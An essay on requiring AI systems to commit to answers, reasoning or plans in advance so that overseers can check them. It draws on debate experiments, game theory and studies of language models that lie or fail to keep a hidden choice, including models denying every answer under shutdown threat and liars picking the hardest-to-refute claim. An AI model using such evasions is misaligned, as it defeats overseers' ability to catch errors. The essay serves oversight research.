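# Making AI systems commit in advance: when it improves oversight and when it backfires

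## What it means to make an AI commit in advance

People who rely on AI systems often have to judge work that they cannot fully check. They can make this easier by having the system record something early, such as its answer to a question or its plan for a task, and comparing what it later says and does with that record. The recorded statement is a commitment, which the AI has to make before a certain event, usually before it learns something that would give it an incentive to change its answer or plan.

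A guessing game shows how committing in advance can prevent cheating. One player thinks of a word and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The answerer can cheat by switching to another word whenever a question comes close, as long as the new word fits every reply so far. The questioner can't detect this by reviewing the replies, because they never contradict each other and the word named at the end fits them all. If the answerer has to write the word on a slip of paper before the first question, the trick stops working, because every reply has to fit that word.

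*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) measures how much a host can prolong a game of Bulls-and-Cows by not committing to a secret number. The host is supposed to pick a five-digit number with no repeated digits, then say after each guess how many digits are right and in place, and how many are right but misplaced. When a simulated host fixed its number at the start, the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average. The average was the same when the host never chose a number and answered each guess as though a number picked at random from those still possible were the secret. The average rose to 8.37 guesses, 41% more, when the host always gave the reply that left the most numbers possible.

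None of the three hosts ever contradicted itself, so checking for contradictions can't distinguish the cheat from the honest host. Someone who played many games might grow suspicious, because every honest game ended by the eighth guess, while only two of the cheat's 300 games ended before it. But a single long game is weak evidence of cheating. Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that only a commitment made before the first guess can rule out cheating.

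### The five choices

The designer of a commitment requirement has to decide what the AI must commit to. The simplest case is an answer, but an AI that has committed only to its answer can still change its reasons. The requirement can also cover the argument for the answer, a forecast, or the steps an agent (an AI system that acts, for example by running code or sending messages) plans to take.

The timing of the commitment also matters. If the answerer in a guessing game writes down the word only after the tenth question, they can change it at any point during the first ten. An AI must therefore record its commitment before it has a reason to change it.

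The designer also chooses who can see the commitment. In the guessing game, the commitment has to protect the guesser without revealing the number. A sealed commitment can do this because the AI fixes it at a known time and it stays hidden from others until a set moment. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a version that needs no trusted third party. A server draws the number, joins it to a long random string, and runs the two through a one-way function that produces a short fingerprint. The guesser gets the fingerprint before the first guess. Nobody can work backwards from it to the number, and the random string stops a guesser from trying all 27,216 possible numbers to see which one matches. At the end, the server reveals both the number and the string, and the guesser's own device recomputes the fingerprint, so the host cannot switch numbers without being detected.

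The fourth choice is whether the AI may change its mind. A locked commitment may not change, and any departure from it counts against the AI. A recorded commitment may change, as long as the overseer can see the change and the reason for it. The slip of paper should be locked, since an honest answerer has no good reason to swap words. But an agent repairing a program may discover midway that its plan rested on a mistake, and locking the plan would penalize the agent for admitting it. Sealing a commitment affects only who can see it, not whether it may change.

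Last, the overseer has to decide which departures from the commitment count as breaches. With the fingerprint, the overseer can determine this by calculation. But if an agent promises to make "only minor changes" to a database and then deletes a column, a person has to judge whether that change was minor, and the agent may well argue that it was.

### Overseers, debate and written reasoning

An overseer is the person, or the weaker AI, that must decide whether to trust or reward an AI's output. The overseer can demonstrate some tasks, and for others, such as a robot doing a backflip, can recognize success without being able to do the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers harder tasks, where even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed,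 and so might any criticism of that criticism.

Irving and colleagues propose having two AI systems debate before a judge who knows less than they do. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. The scheme relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

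Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge hears only one line of argument, chosen by two strong opponents, rather than every consideration for and against every destination. If each debater made its best argument at every step, that line is evidence about all the others.

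In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, each debater commits to an answer before the arguments begin, where the opponent and judge can see it, and loses by switching. For example, in a debate about where to go on vacation, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If Alice then says "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. They concede that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue. They defend it by assuming that training has already taught both debaters to use the best arguments available, which isn't true of a debater that is still learning. Later designs restrict debaters further, for instance through cross-examination, in which a copy of a debater answers a question without having seen the later part of the debate.

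With one AI and no opponent, the overseer often has to rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. People can read it far more easily than they can read the model's internal activations. Its value as evidence depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, describe a case in which a correct answer comes with unfaithful reasoning. A capable model is given an easy question along with written reasoning that contains a mistake. If the model ignores the mistake and answers correctly, the reasoning is unfaithful because it leads to a different answer. An overseer who held the model to that reasoning would be enforcing an account that had no part in producing the answer.

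### Commitments and settled answers

Several papers from 2026 use "commit" in a different sense. Cox and colleagues call an answer "pre-committed" when the model has determined it before writing any reasoning, and they could often predict the final answer from the model's activations at that point. Jo (2026) uses the term "answer pre-commitment" in *Committed Before Reasoning*. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define "commitment" as the point where the model's preference among the possible answers stops changing, which may come before any answer is visible. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's decision to use a tool.

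"Settled answer" is a less confusing name for all of these. Nobody required the model to settle on an answer, and no overseer saw it do so. If the model changes its settled answer during later reasoning, it breaks no commitment, and an overseer who reads only the text will never know. Conversely, a model that has to state an answer first is bound by it even if it barely preferred that answer to the alternatives.

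### Whether a model holds a choice it has not written down

Letting a language model decide privately and asking it afterwards what it decided may not be enough, because it may never have made a decision.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses twenty questions as an example. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, plays the game, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names one that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a lesson for students, compares it to John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, where there is no object at the start and the questions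 gradually produce one.

At every turn, a chat system feeds the conversation back into the model, which computes its next words from that text. Kocakir and Ugurdag considered where else a secret could be stored. The model's weights are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. The cache that speeds up generation holds only what the model computed from the text. The software picks each next token (a word or part of one) at random according to the probabilities that the model assigns, and the only trace of that choice is the token itself.

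*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how to show that a model had not chosen an answer before giving it. An experimenter tells the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE", with random sampling switched off so that every run is identical. The experimenter then switches sampling on and asks for the number. If the runs produce different numbers, none of them had chosen beforehand, because they all shared one state until that last step.

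*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves this. Suppose two words still fit everything in the conversation, and the correct reply to the next guess depends on which one is the secret. An agent that sees only the conversation will give each reply with the same probability whichever word is the secret, so it cannot be reliably right in both cases. The proof does not rule out a model that answers consistently by always settling on the same word after the same opening, but anyone could learn that model's secret by starting the game again.

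Tests support the argument. Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with models for four turns, then copied each conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. Four models without private memory confirmed the revealed word and no other in only 2% to 12% of games.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, set up an exchange in which a model says it has thought of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model has chosen a number, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to one. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05 because the models said no to nearly everything. A total near one does not prove that a choice exists. One version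 of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. With random selection turned almost off, it said yes to 7 about nine times in ten and seldom to anything else, which resembles a fixed choice, but the same one in every conversation.

Researchers disagree about how to describe this failure. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models after each turn, in a side branch of the conversation, which target they had selected. The reply changed at least once in nearly every dialogue, which they interpreted as drift in an internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the side question adds new text, so the reply shows only what the model favours after reading it. That interpretation seems safer because it doesn't assume the model had made a choice that could drift. Under either interpretation, what the model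 reports at the end gives an overseer poor evidence of what, if anything, it chose at the start.

Most of these models are now old, but a more recent test found the same failure. On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT Voice. In every game, it said that it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possible number. When they guessed it, ChatGPT Voice told them that only two digits were correct and in the right position. Five games on one account in one day are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they are enough to show that the problem persists.

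Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models hold concepts in their activations without writing them down, and can describe them when asked. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives an example in which a model was told to count to five and introspect. Its output contained only the counting, while concepts such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" were active internally. But the model computes these activations from the text so far, so they do not provide the missing record of a choice made by chance. An overseer without access to the model's internals also cannot check them.

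Writing the choice down largely fixes the problem. Shanahan and colleagues suggested that the model record it in a hidden monologue or in an encoded note in the visible conversation. When Baldelli and colleagues gave their four models a short private note and a fixed routine for rewriting it each turn, consistency at Hangman rose to between 76% and 100%. The method was less reliable in a second game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and where one of the four models reached only 18%. Keeping the whole hidden chain of thought between turns also worked well at Hangman, but took about ten times as much text. Many commercial systems discard that reasoning after each turn. Some newer ones keep it, which helps only if the model wrote its choice there.

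A written choice still needs someone to check it. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models play twenty questions and state their selected object in a separate field on every turn. They then split each game into parallel copies and asked about a different remaining object in each. With nothing at stake, none of the three models denied every object. When the instructions threatened shutdown for losing, Qwen-3-235B did so in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did. To deny every object, a model must either contradict the one it wrote down earlier or write down a new one. Anyone comparing the fields from turn to turn would see either one, but a guesser who sees only "yes" or "no" would not.

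## Deciding whether a commitment will help

Before requiring a commitment, a designer should ask who gains from choosing later. A dishonest system can wait for the overseer's question and then give whichever account fits, while an honest system can correct itself if it learns something in the meantime. A commitment that can't be changed prevents both, so it helps only when the dishonest system had more to gain from waiting than the honest one.

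Suppose an overseer has time to ask only one of two questions about an answer. The answer is wrong, but a dishonest system can defend it with either of two explanations, one that holds up only under the first question and one that holds up only under the second. If the system can choose its explanation after it gets the question, the overseer never catches it. If it has to commit to an explanation beforehand and the overseer tosses a coin to choose the question, the overseer catches it half the time.

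An honest system has to follow the same rule. If it is right 70% of the time at first and 90% of the time after seeing later evidence, locking in its first answer causes 20 more wrong answers in every hundred.

Let p be the share of systems that are dishonest. Locking prevents 0.5p errors and adds 0.2(1 − p). If both kinds of error are equally bad, locking helps only when 0.5p is larger than 0.2(1 − p), which means p is above 2/7, or about 29%. If all the systems are copies of one model, p is better understood as the probability that this model is lying about this kind of task. Either way, p is probably the number the designer knows least about.

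The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If an undetected lie is ten times as bad as an honest mistake, locking helps once p exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. If no useful evidence arrives between the commitment and the check, as with the secret word on a slip of paper, locking does no harm to an honest system, so it helps no matter how rare liars are.

A commitment helps less if the liar can guess which question the overseer will ask. If the overseer asks the same question 80% of the time, a committed liar will prepare for that question and be caught only 20% of the time, and the threshold rises to 50%. A liar can also avoid being caught by committing to something vague enough to cover both stories. An overseer with time to ask both questions doesn't need a commitment, because each story fails at least one of them.

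### Letting the system change its answer

If a commitment is recorded, the honest system can still use the new evidence, and the overseer can see which systems changed their answers. If the evidence never leads the honest system to abandon a right answer, that system changes its answer in 20% of cases. The liar changes its answer in the 50% of cases where the overseer asks the question that would expose its first answer as false. A liar is therefore 2.5 times as likely as an honest system to change its answer.

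A change is some evidence of lying, but not proof. When 2/7 of systems are dishonest, exactly half of all changes come from liars. A locked commitment in effect treats every change as a lie, so it breaks even at that point.

An overseer who can see the changes can examine the reasons for them instead. Say it rejects 80% of the liars' changes and 10% of the honest ones, and goes back to the first answer whenever it wrongly rejects an honest change. The expected number of errors per hundred cases is then:

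| Share of systems that are dishonest | Free to choose late | Locked commitment | Recorded commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 32 | 17 |
| 30% | 37 | 36 | 26 |
| 70% | 73 | 44 | 46 |

With these numbers, the recorded commitment is the best of the three when between about 5% and 64% of systems are dishonest. But this depends on the overseer's ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. If the overseer rejected honest and dishonest changes at the same rate, the range in which a recorded commitment is best would disappear.

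That worry is serious, because the overseer needs help when it can't judge the work. But the reason for a single change is often easier to check than a whole answer. The overseer can check whether the cited evidence arrived after the first answer and whether it is relevant to the change. The honest system also has to change its answer when the evidence warrants it, and stating an answer early may make that less likely.

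*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) discusses a similar rule in English criminal law. Under a 1994 act, defendants may still rely in court on something they did not mention when the police questioned them, but the delay may harm their defence. The court can also ask why they did not mention it earlier.

### Statements with nothing behind them

In all of these examples, the commitment is valuable because of the later check. If the overseer never asked a question, the recorded story would be just another claim. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't verify, and have worked out how much information it can convey.

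The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In a common version, the fact is a random number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose that same number, while the sender wants the receiver to choose one that is higher by a fixed amount, b.

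An AI adviser may know how much money a project needs but always prefer a slightly larger budget. If the client believed the adviser's figure, the adviser would inflate it. If the client subtracted the expected excess, the adviser would inflate the figure further. The adviser therefore can't credibly report an exact figure, and at best can reveal only a range that contains the true number.

The ranges must be sized so that, when the true number lies on the border between two of them, the adviser is indifferent between naming the lower range and the upper one. The client responds to a range by choosing its midpoint, so the budget the adviser wants at the border must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it.

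If b is 0.12, only two ranges fit, one from 0 to 0.26 and the other from 0.26 to 1. The client chooses 0.13 or 0.63, and an adviser at the 0.26 border wants 0.38, halfway between them. If b is 0.01, up to seven ranges fit. Once b reaches 0.25, there is only one range, and the message conveys nothing.

*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes a more extreme case, in which the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the facts are. No equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own) then conveys any information. An AI that wants approval regardless of the quality of its work is such a sender, so its assurance alone should not count as evidence that the work is good.

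The model assumes that the sender knows the fact exactly, that both sides know the bias b, that the receiver can't check the message, and that both play their best strategies. Current language models don't satisfy the last assumption. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight of them in the sender's role, told them the number, the bias and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. They scored the messages from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information). With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18, but the language models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format.

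The models typically stated the true number plus their bias instead of naming a range. A receiver who knows this can subtract the bias and recover the number, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

Some models can be strategic. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the four reasoning models how many ranges the equilibrium has, those models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The four older models almost never did. Training that rewards a model for getting its way might teach it to do this without a hint. A real overseer seldom knows the size or direction of the AI's bias, so the overseer can't simply subtract the bias.

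The overseer could also commit in advance to how it will respond. Hart and colleagues give an example in which the adviser has a bias of 0.25. Without a commitment, the adviser's message is useless, so the client always chooses 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12. If the client promises in advance to choose the stated number plus 0.25, the adviser has no reason to lie, because telling the truth gets it exactly what it wants. The client is always wrong by 0.25, but its average squared error falls to 1/16. The promise works only if the client keeps it after learning the true number, when it would rather not add the 0.25.

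### Evidence that a system can hide but not forge

In many cases the overseer gains nothing from such a promise. Hart and colleagues consider a dean who wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, while the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but can't invent it.

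If the dean decides after seeing the evidence, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean can't tell them from professors with none. The dean knows this and pays everyone who shows nothing 50, the average value of the two groups combined.

The best salary policy the dean can announce in advance produces the same salaries as deciding afterwards. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the policy would have to pay at least as much for bad evidence as for none. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them more would move both salaries away from what the dean wants.

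*Evidence games* (*American Economic Review*, 2017) proves the general theorem that the two procedures give the same outcome under certain conditions. The 2015 version shows that each condition is needed by giving a counterexample for each. The theorem is about the decision-maker's commitment to a reward policy, and doesn't imply that a commitment by the AI is useless.

One group of conditions concerns the evidence. The system must be unable to forge evidence and always able to show everything it has. If a system with evidence A can pass for one with evidence B, and a system with B can pass for one with C, then a system with A must also be able to pass for one with C. The system must show everything when hiding evidence would gain it nothing. If the overseer receives evidence that it did not expect anyone to show, it must assume that this is all the evidence the system has.

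The other conditions concern the two sides' preferences. The system always prefers a higher reward, whatever evidence it has. The overseer has a single ideal reward for any belief about the system, and the further the reward is above or below that ideal, the worse the overseer does.

Several of these conditions can fail for a trained AI. A language model can make up the output of a test it never ran, though the overseer can prevent this by running the tests itself or by collecting logs that the model can't edit. Ensuring that the model can show everything relevant is harder, since it may be unable to report what produced its answer.

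The AI may also want something other than the highest reward. Hart and colleagues give an example in which a professor with bad evidence, who is worth 30, wants a salary as close to 50 as possible. The only other type has no evidence and is worth 60, and the two are equally common. Without a promise, the dean can't tell them apart and pays both 45. If the dean promises 75 for no evidence and 30 for bad evidence, the professor with bad evidence reveals it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then overpays one type by 15 and pays the other correctly, instead of being wrong by 15 about both. A model might have similar preferences if it wanted a middling score, perhaps to avoid attracting more tests.

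Overseers also often have to accept or reject work rather than choose a reward on a scale. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that an equilibrium with the required lean towards truth may not exist for such decisions. In its example, a regulator is deciding whether to approve an aircraft design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. For two-thirds of bad designs, the manufacturer has bad test results, which it may hide. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good design and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so it should approve only if the design has more than a two-thirds chance of being good.

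If manufacturers always disclosed bad results, a design with none reported would have a 3/4 chance of being good. The regulator would approve it, so manufacturers would start hiding their bad results. If they always hid them, the chance would fall to 1/2 and the regulator would reject every design. Manufacturers would then gain nothing by hiding, and any that lean towards truth would go back to disclosing, so neither policy is stable.

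A promise wouldn't help this regulator either. If it promised to approve every design submitted without bad results, manufacturers would hide their bad results and the regulator would lose 0.5 per design on average. It would do better to get the test results itself.

### Which side should move first

The liar with two stories wins by moving second, after it has heard the question. In any zero-sum game, seeing your opponent's move before choosing your own can't hurt you if you can work out the best reply. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found the same thing in a model of debate. In their model, both debaters choose their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing facts about the world to a judge. The model simplifies the debate that Irving and colleagues tested, in which the facts are the pixels of an image.

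The judge's final belief can depend on who argues first, and any difference favours the debater who argues second. Kovařík and Carey therefore choose the order at random. A random order is fair to the debaters but doesn't make the result accurate, because the best answer can lie anywhere between the beliefs that the two orders would produce. The second debater's advantage disappears if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact that matters.

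Overseeing an AI isn't always zero-sum, since both sides may want the overseer to accept a correct answer. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this mixture of shared and opposed aims in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A powerful "prover" tries to get a weaker "verifier" to say yes to every problem, while the verifier tries to give the right answer, so they want the same thing when the right answer is yes.

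Here, moving first means committing to a whole strategy, such as a neural network's weights, rather than to one answer. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the prover chooses its strategy, the verifier chooses its own, and the problem appears.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because any pattern in them would help the verifier spot the cases where the answer is no. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can always give that problem's answer, and it never learns to check anything. If both choose at the same time, before seeing the problem, they may learn a good way of checking, or they may get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover.

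Commitment works reliably only when the verifier commits before the prover does and before the problem appears. In every equilibrium of games with this order, a helpful prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is, and no prover can convince it of a yes when the answer is no. A verifier that expects the prover to adapt will choose a rule that only valid proofs can pass, so the prover can do no better than look for valid proofs.

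In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to fool.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar result for a verifier that faces both helpful and "sneaky" provers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends that result to a system in which one model solves the problem, possibly incorrectly, and another rewrites the solution for the verifier.

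The result in Anil and colleagues' original analysis depends on the verifier being able to perform a reliable check. Such a check exists for finding a plus sign, but may not exist for judging a research plan. Training also has to reach the equilibrium. For the orders where the verifier leads, they showed this only on a toy problem and only when training started close to a solution.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) reverses the order. The prover, which makes the argument, commits to its strategy before the estimator, which judges how likely the steps are to be true. A prover that always gives correct answers wins against any estimator, so it loses nothing by going first, but the estimator's strategy has to be built in response to a particular prover.

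These results fit a simple rule. A side can safely commit first if it has a strategy that works against every reply, such as a sound proof or a sound check. A side that has to adapt to the reply should wait. The honest system that is right 70% of the time at first needs to adapt, so locking its answer hurts.

### Committing the overseer instead

An overseer that commits to its marking criteria before seeing the AI's work can't adjust them afterwards to suit an answer it finds persuasive. It can also publish the criteria if only good work can meet them. Otherwise, publishing them would show the AI which weaknesses to exploit.

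The overseer should publish only the general rule and keep the particular test secret. In the example with two stories, the overseer can safely announce "I will ask one of these two questions at random," but announcing which question lets the liar choose the story it won't expose. The overseer should draw the question after the AI has committed, or draw it earlier and keep it sealed until then.

An overseer can also write down its own answer before it sees the AI's, in the hope that this will stop it from adopting whatever the AI says. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included this step. The researchers gave 106 people 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw the answer of a GPT-4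 model, which they knew was usually but not always right, and updated their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and updated again.

Their confidence in the model's answer rose after they did research meant to help them catch its mistakes. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. They were right on 73% to 74% of questions, while the model alone was right on 75%, so as a group they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without looking anything up.

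Recording a first estimate clearly didn't prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. It may have reduced the bias, but we can't tell, because everyone in the study recorded an estimate first and there was no comparison group. The questions also gave the step little chance to work, because people with no real opinion have little basis for resisting a confident answer. On average, participants' first estimates gave the correct answer odds equivalent to a probability of about 54%, barely better than guessing.

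Locking those estimates would have been worse, since participants would have been right only a little more than half the time. An overseer's first answer is more useful as a record, because it shows how much the AI has changed the overseer's view and whether the overseer knew enough to disagree.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. They suspect that many participants answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That raises the score but provides no oversight on the questions that most need it. If participants had recorded their own answers first, this would have been easy to check.

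Committing to criteria might help an overseer more than committing to an answer. Many participants took the absence of contradicting information as support for the model's answer. One wrote that there was no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and became more confident in a wrong answer. An overseer could guard against this by writing down, before doing any research, what it would expect to find if the answer were wrong and where it would look. Recchia and colleagues did not test this.

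They did test something close to it by also giving half of the participants a list of research questions to help them check the answer. These participants did no better than the rest. But the list came from the same model that wrote the answer. When the model's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. An overseer who wants to commit to a way of checking an AI should not let that AI choose the method.

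## Committing debaters to an answer

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested their rule against switching answers. They used images because language models were still too weak to debate in words. Two players see a picture of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small neural network, does not. The players take turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, and the judge decides from those pixels which digit the picture shows. One player always argues for the true digit and the other for a false one.

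The game was run with and without a commitment. With a commitment, the liar names a false digit before anyone reveals a pixel, and the judge picks whichever of the two claimed digits fits the pixels better. Without a commitment, the liar names no digit and wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong. The table shows how often the honest player won.

| Pixels | Who moves first | No commitment | Commitment |
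|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

On average, naming the lie first cut the liar's wins from 40.3% to 14.8% of games with four pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

The commitment helped most when the honest player moved first, because the liar then revealed the last pixel. Without a commitment, the honest player did 17 percentage points worse by moving first with four pixels, and 14 points worse with six. With a commitment, the difference was only 3 points in both cases. An uncommitted liar can use the last pixel to push the judge towards whichever false digit the earlier pixels happen to fit, while one that has already named a digit can only use it to support that digit.

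### What the figures measure

Without a commitment, the judge considers ten digits instead of two, but the result is the same as if the liar named its digit after the last pixel. The liar would then name the false digit that the judge found most likely, and it would win if the judge preferred that digit to the true one. This happens exactly when the judge's top choice among all ten is wrong. Each pair of figures therefore shows the effect of making the liar choose earlier.

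The better-known comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commitment. Irving and colleagues report that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. To score 59.4%, the judge saw six random pixels and chose among ten digits, so guessing would score 10%. In the debates with a commitment, the players selected the pixels and the judge chose between two digits, so guessing would score 50%.

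It is fairer to compare the 59.4% with the 74.4% from debates without a commitment, because the judge chose from ten digits in both. By that comparison, debate added 15 points and the commitment added another 14.5. With four pixels, debate added 11.5 points and the commitment added another 25.5.

The commitment stopped the liar from switching answers, but it also revealed to the honest player which lie to refute. If the liar has claimed an 8, the honest player can look for ink where an 8 would have none. A sealed commitment would separate these effects, but Irving and colleagues did not test one.

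### What the digit game leaves out

The players in this experiment chose their moves using Monte Carlo tree search, without any training in debate. Before each move, the search tried 10,000 possible continuations and scored the results with the judge itself, which approximates the best possible play against that judge. Trained debaters might be better at lying than at refuting lies, or the reverse, and this could change the size of the commitment's effect.

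Irving and colleagues modeled a commitment by playing a separate game for each of the nine false digits and giving the liar the win if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because the search is partly random, taking the best of nine results lets the liar win some games by luck. They reduced this advantage by averaging three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate was 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six, so the averaging accounts for little of the commitment's effect.

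The researchers trained the judge beforehand and kept it fixed. A person might have noticed an uncommitted liar shifting its case from one digit to another, but this judge saw only the final set of pixels. The players also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a language model can make up its evidence. They could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show, just as the professors could hide a rejected paper but not invent an accepted one.

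Most of the lies that succeeded despite the commitment were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. The honest player could have refuted an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let players show only pixels with ink in them. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably caused the pattern. The pattern also shows that a liar who has to commit would choose the claim its opponent is least able to disprove.

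The most serious limitation for a designer is that the honest player always knew the right digit, so locking its answer could never lock in a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how much commitment weakens a liar, but not whether it can also harm an honest debater.

No published experiment with language models seems to have repeated the comparison by running the same debates with and without the rule. In most later experiments, researchers assigned each debater one of two answers at the start, so the commitment was part of the set-up. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) enforces the commitment through the judge, who is told to rule only on whether a debater's original answer is correct, so the debater gains nothing by correcting itself later. The available evidence about commitment in these debates comes from experiments that varied something else.

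### Choosing a side or being given one

A model's choice of answer gives the judge some evidence, but the model may also commit itself to a mistake. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined what happens when a model does this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with two possible answers per question. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lesser ability judged. The researchers also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer while the judge asks it questions.

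They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly instead of running new debates in which models chose a side. They then went back to the debates with assigned sides and labelled the debater that had defended Gemini's answer as the one that "chose" it. This shows how judges respond when a model defends what it believes, including its own mistakes, but can't show whether choosing an answer would change how a model argues.

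The model's own answer was right on 88% of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions with images. Judges who heard only the consultant were about as likely to believe the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges who heard a debate rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

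If there are two possible answers and one debater defends the wrong one, the other has to defend the right one. Holding a model to an honest mistake therefore does less harm in a debate than when it argues alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest a future experiment in which both debaters choose their answers freely, which they think might improve the judge's accuracy. But two copies of one model could choose the same wrong answer, and then nobody would argue against it.

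A drawback of assigning sides is that experiments could make lying look harder than it would be for a model inclined to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found, on subjective questions, that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. A model assigned the wrong answer may therefore argue for it poorly if it would have given the right answer on its own. Kenton and colleagues also note that their models' honesty training may have handicapped the dishonest side.

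### Speaking at the same time or in turn

Debaters who have fixed their answers can still adapt their arguments. If they speak in turn, the second debater sees the first one's argument before writing its own, while if they speak simultaneously, each sees only the arguments from earlier rounds. Kenton and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right.

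Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found the same with a different measure. They object to comparing methods by the judge's accuracy alone, because a method with no oversight can score highly. If an AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it, the judge is right whenever the AI is, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems.

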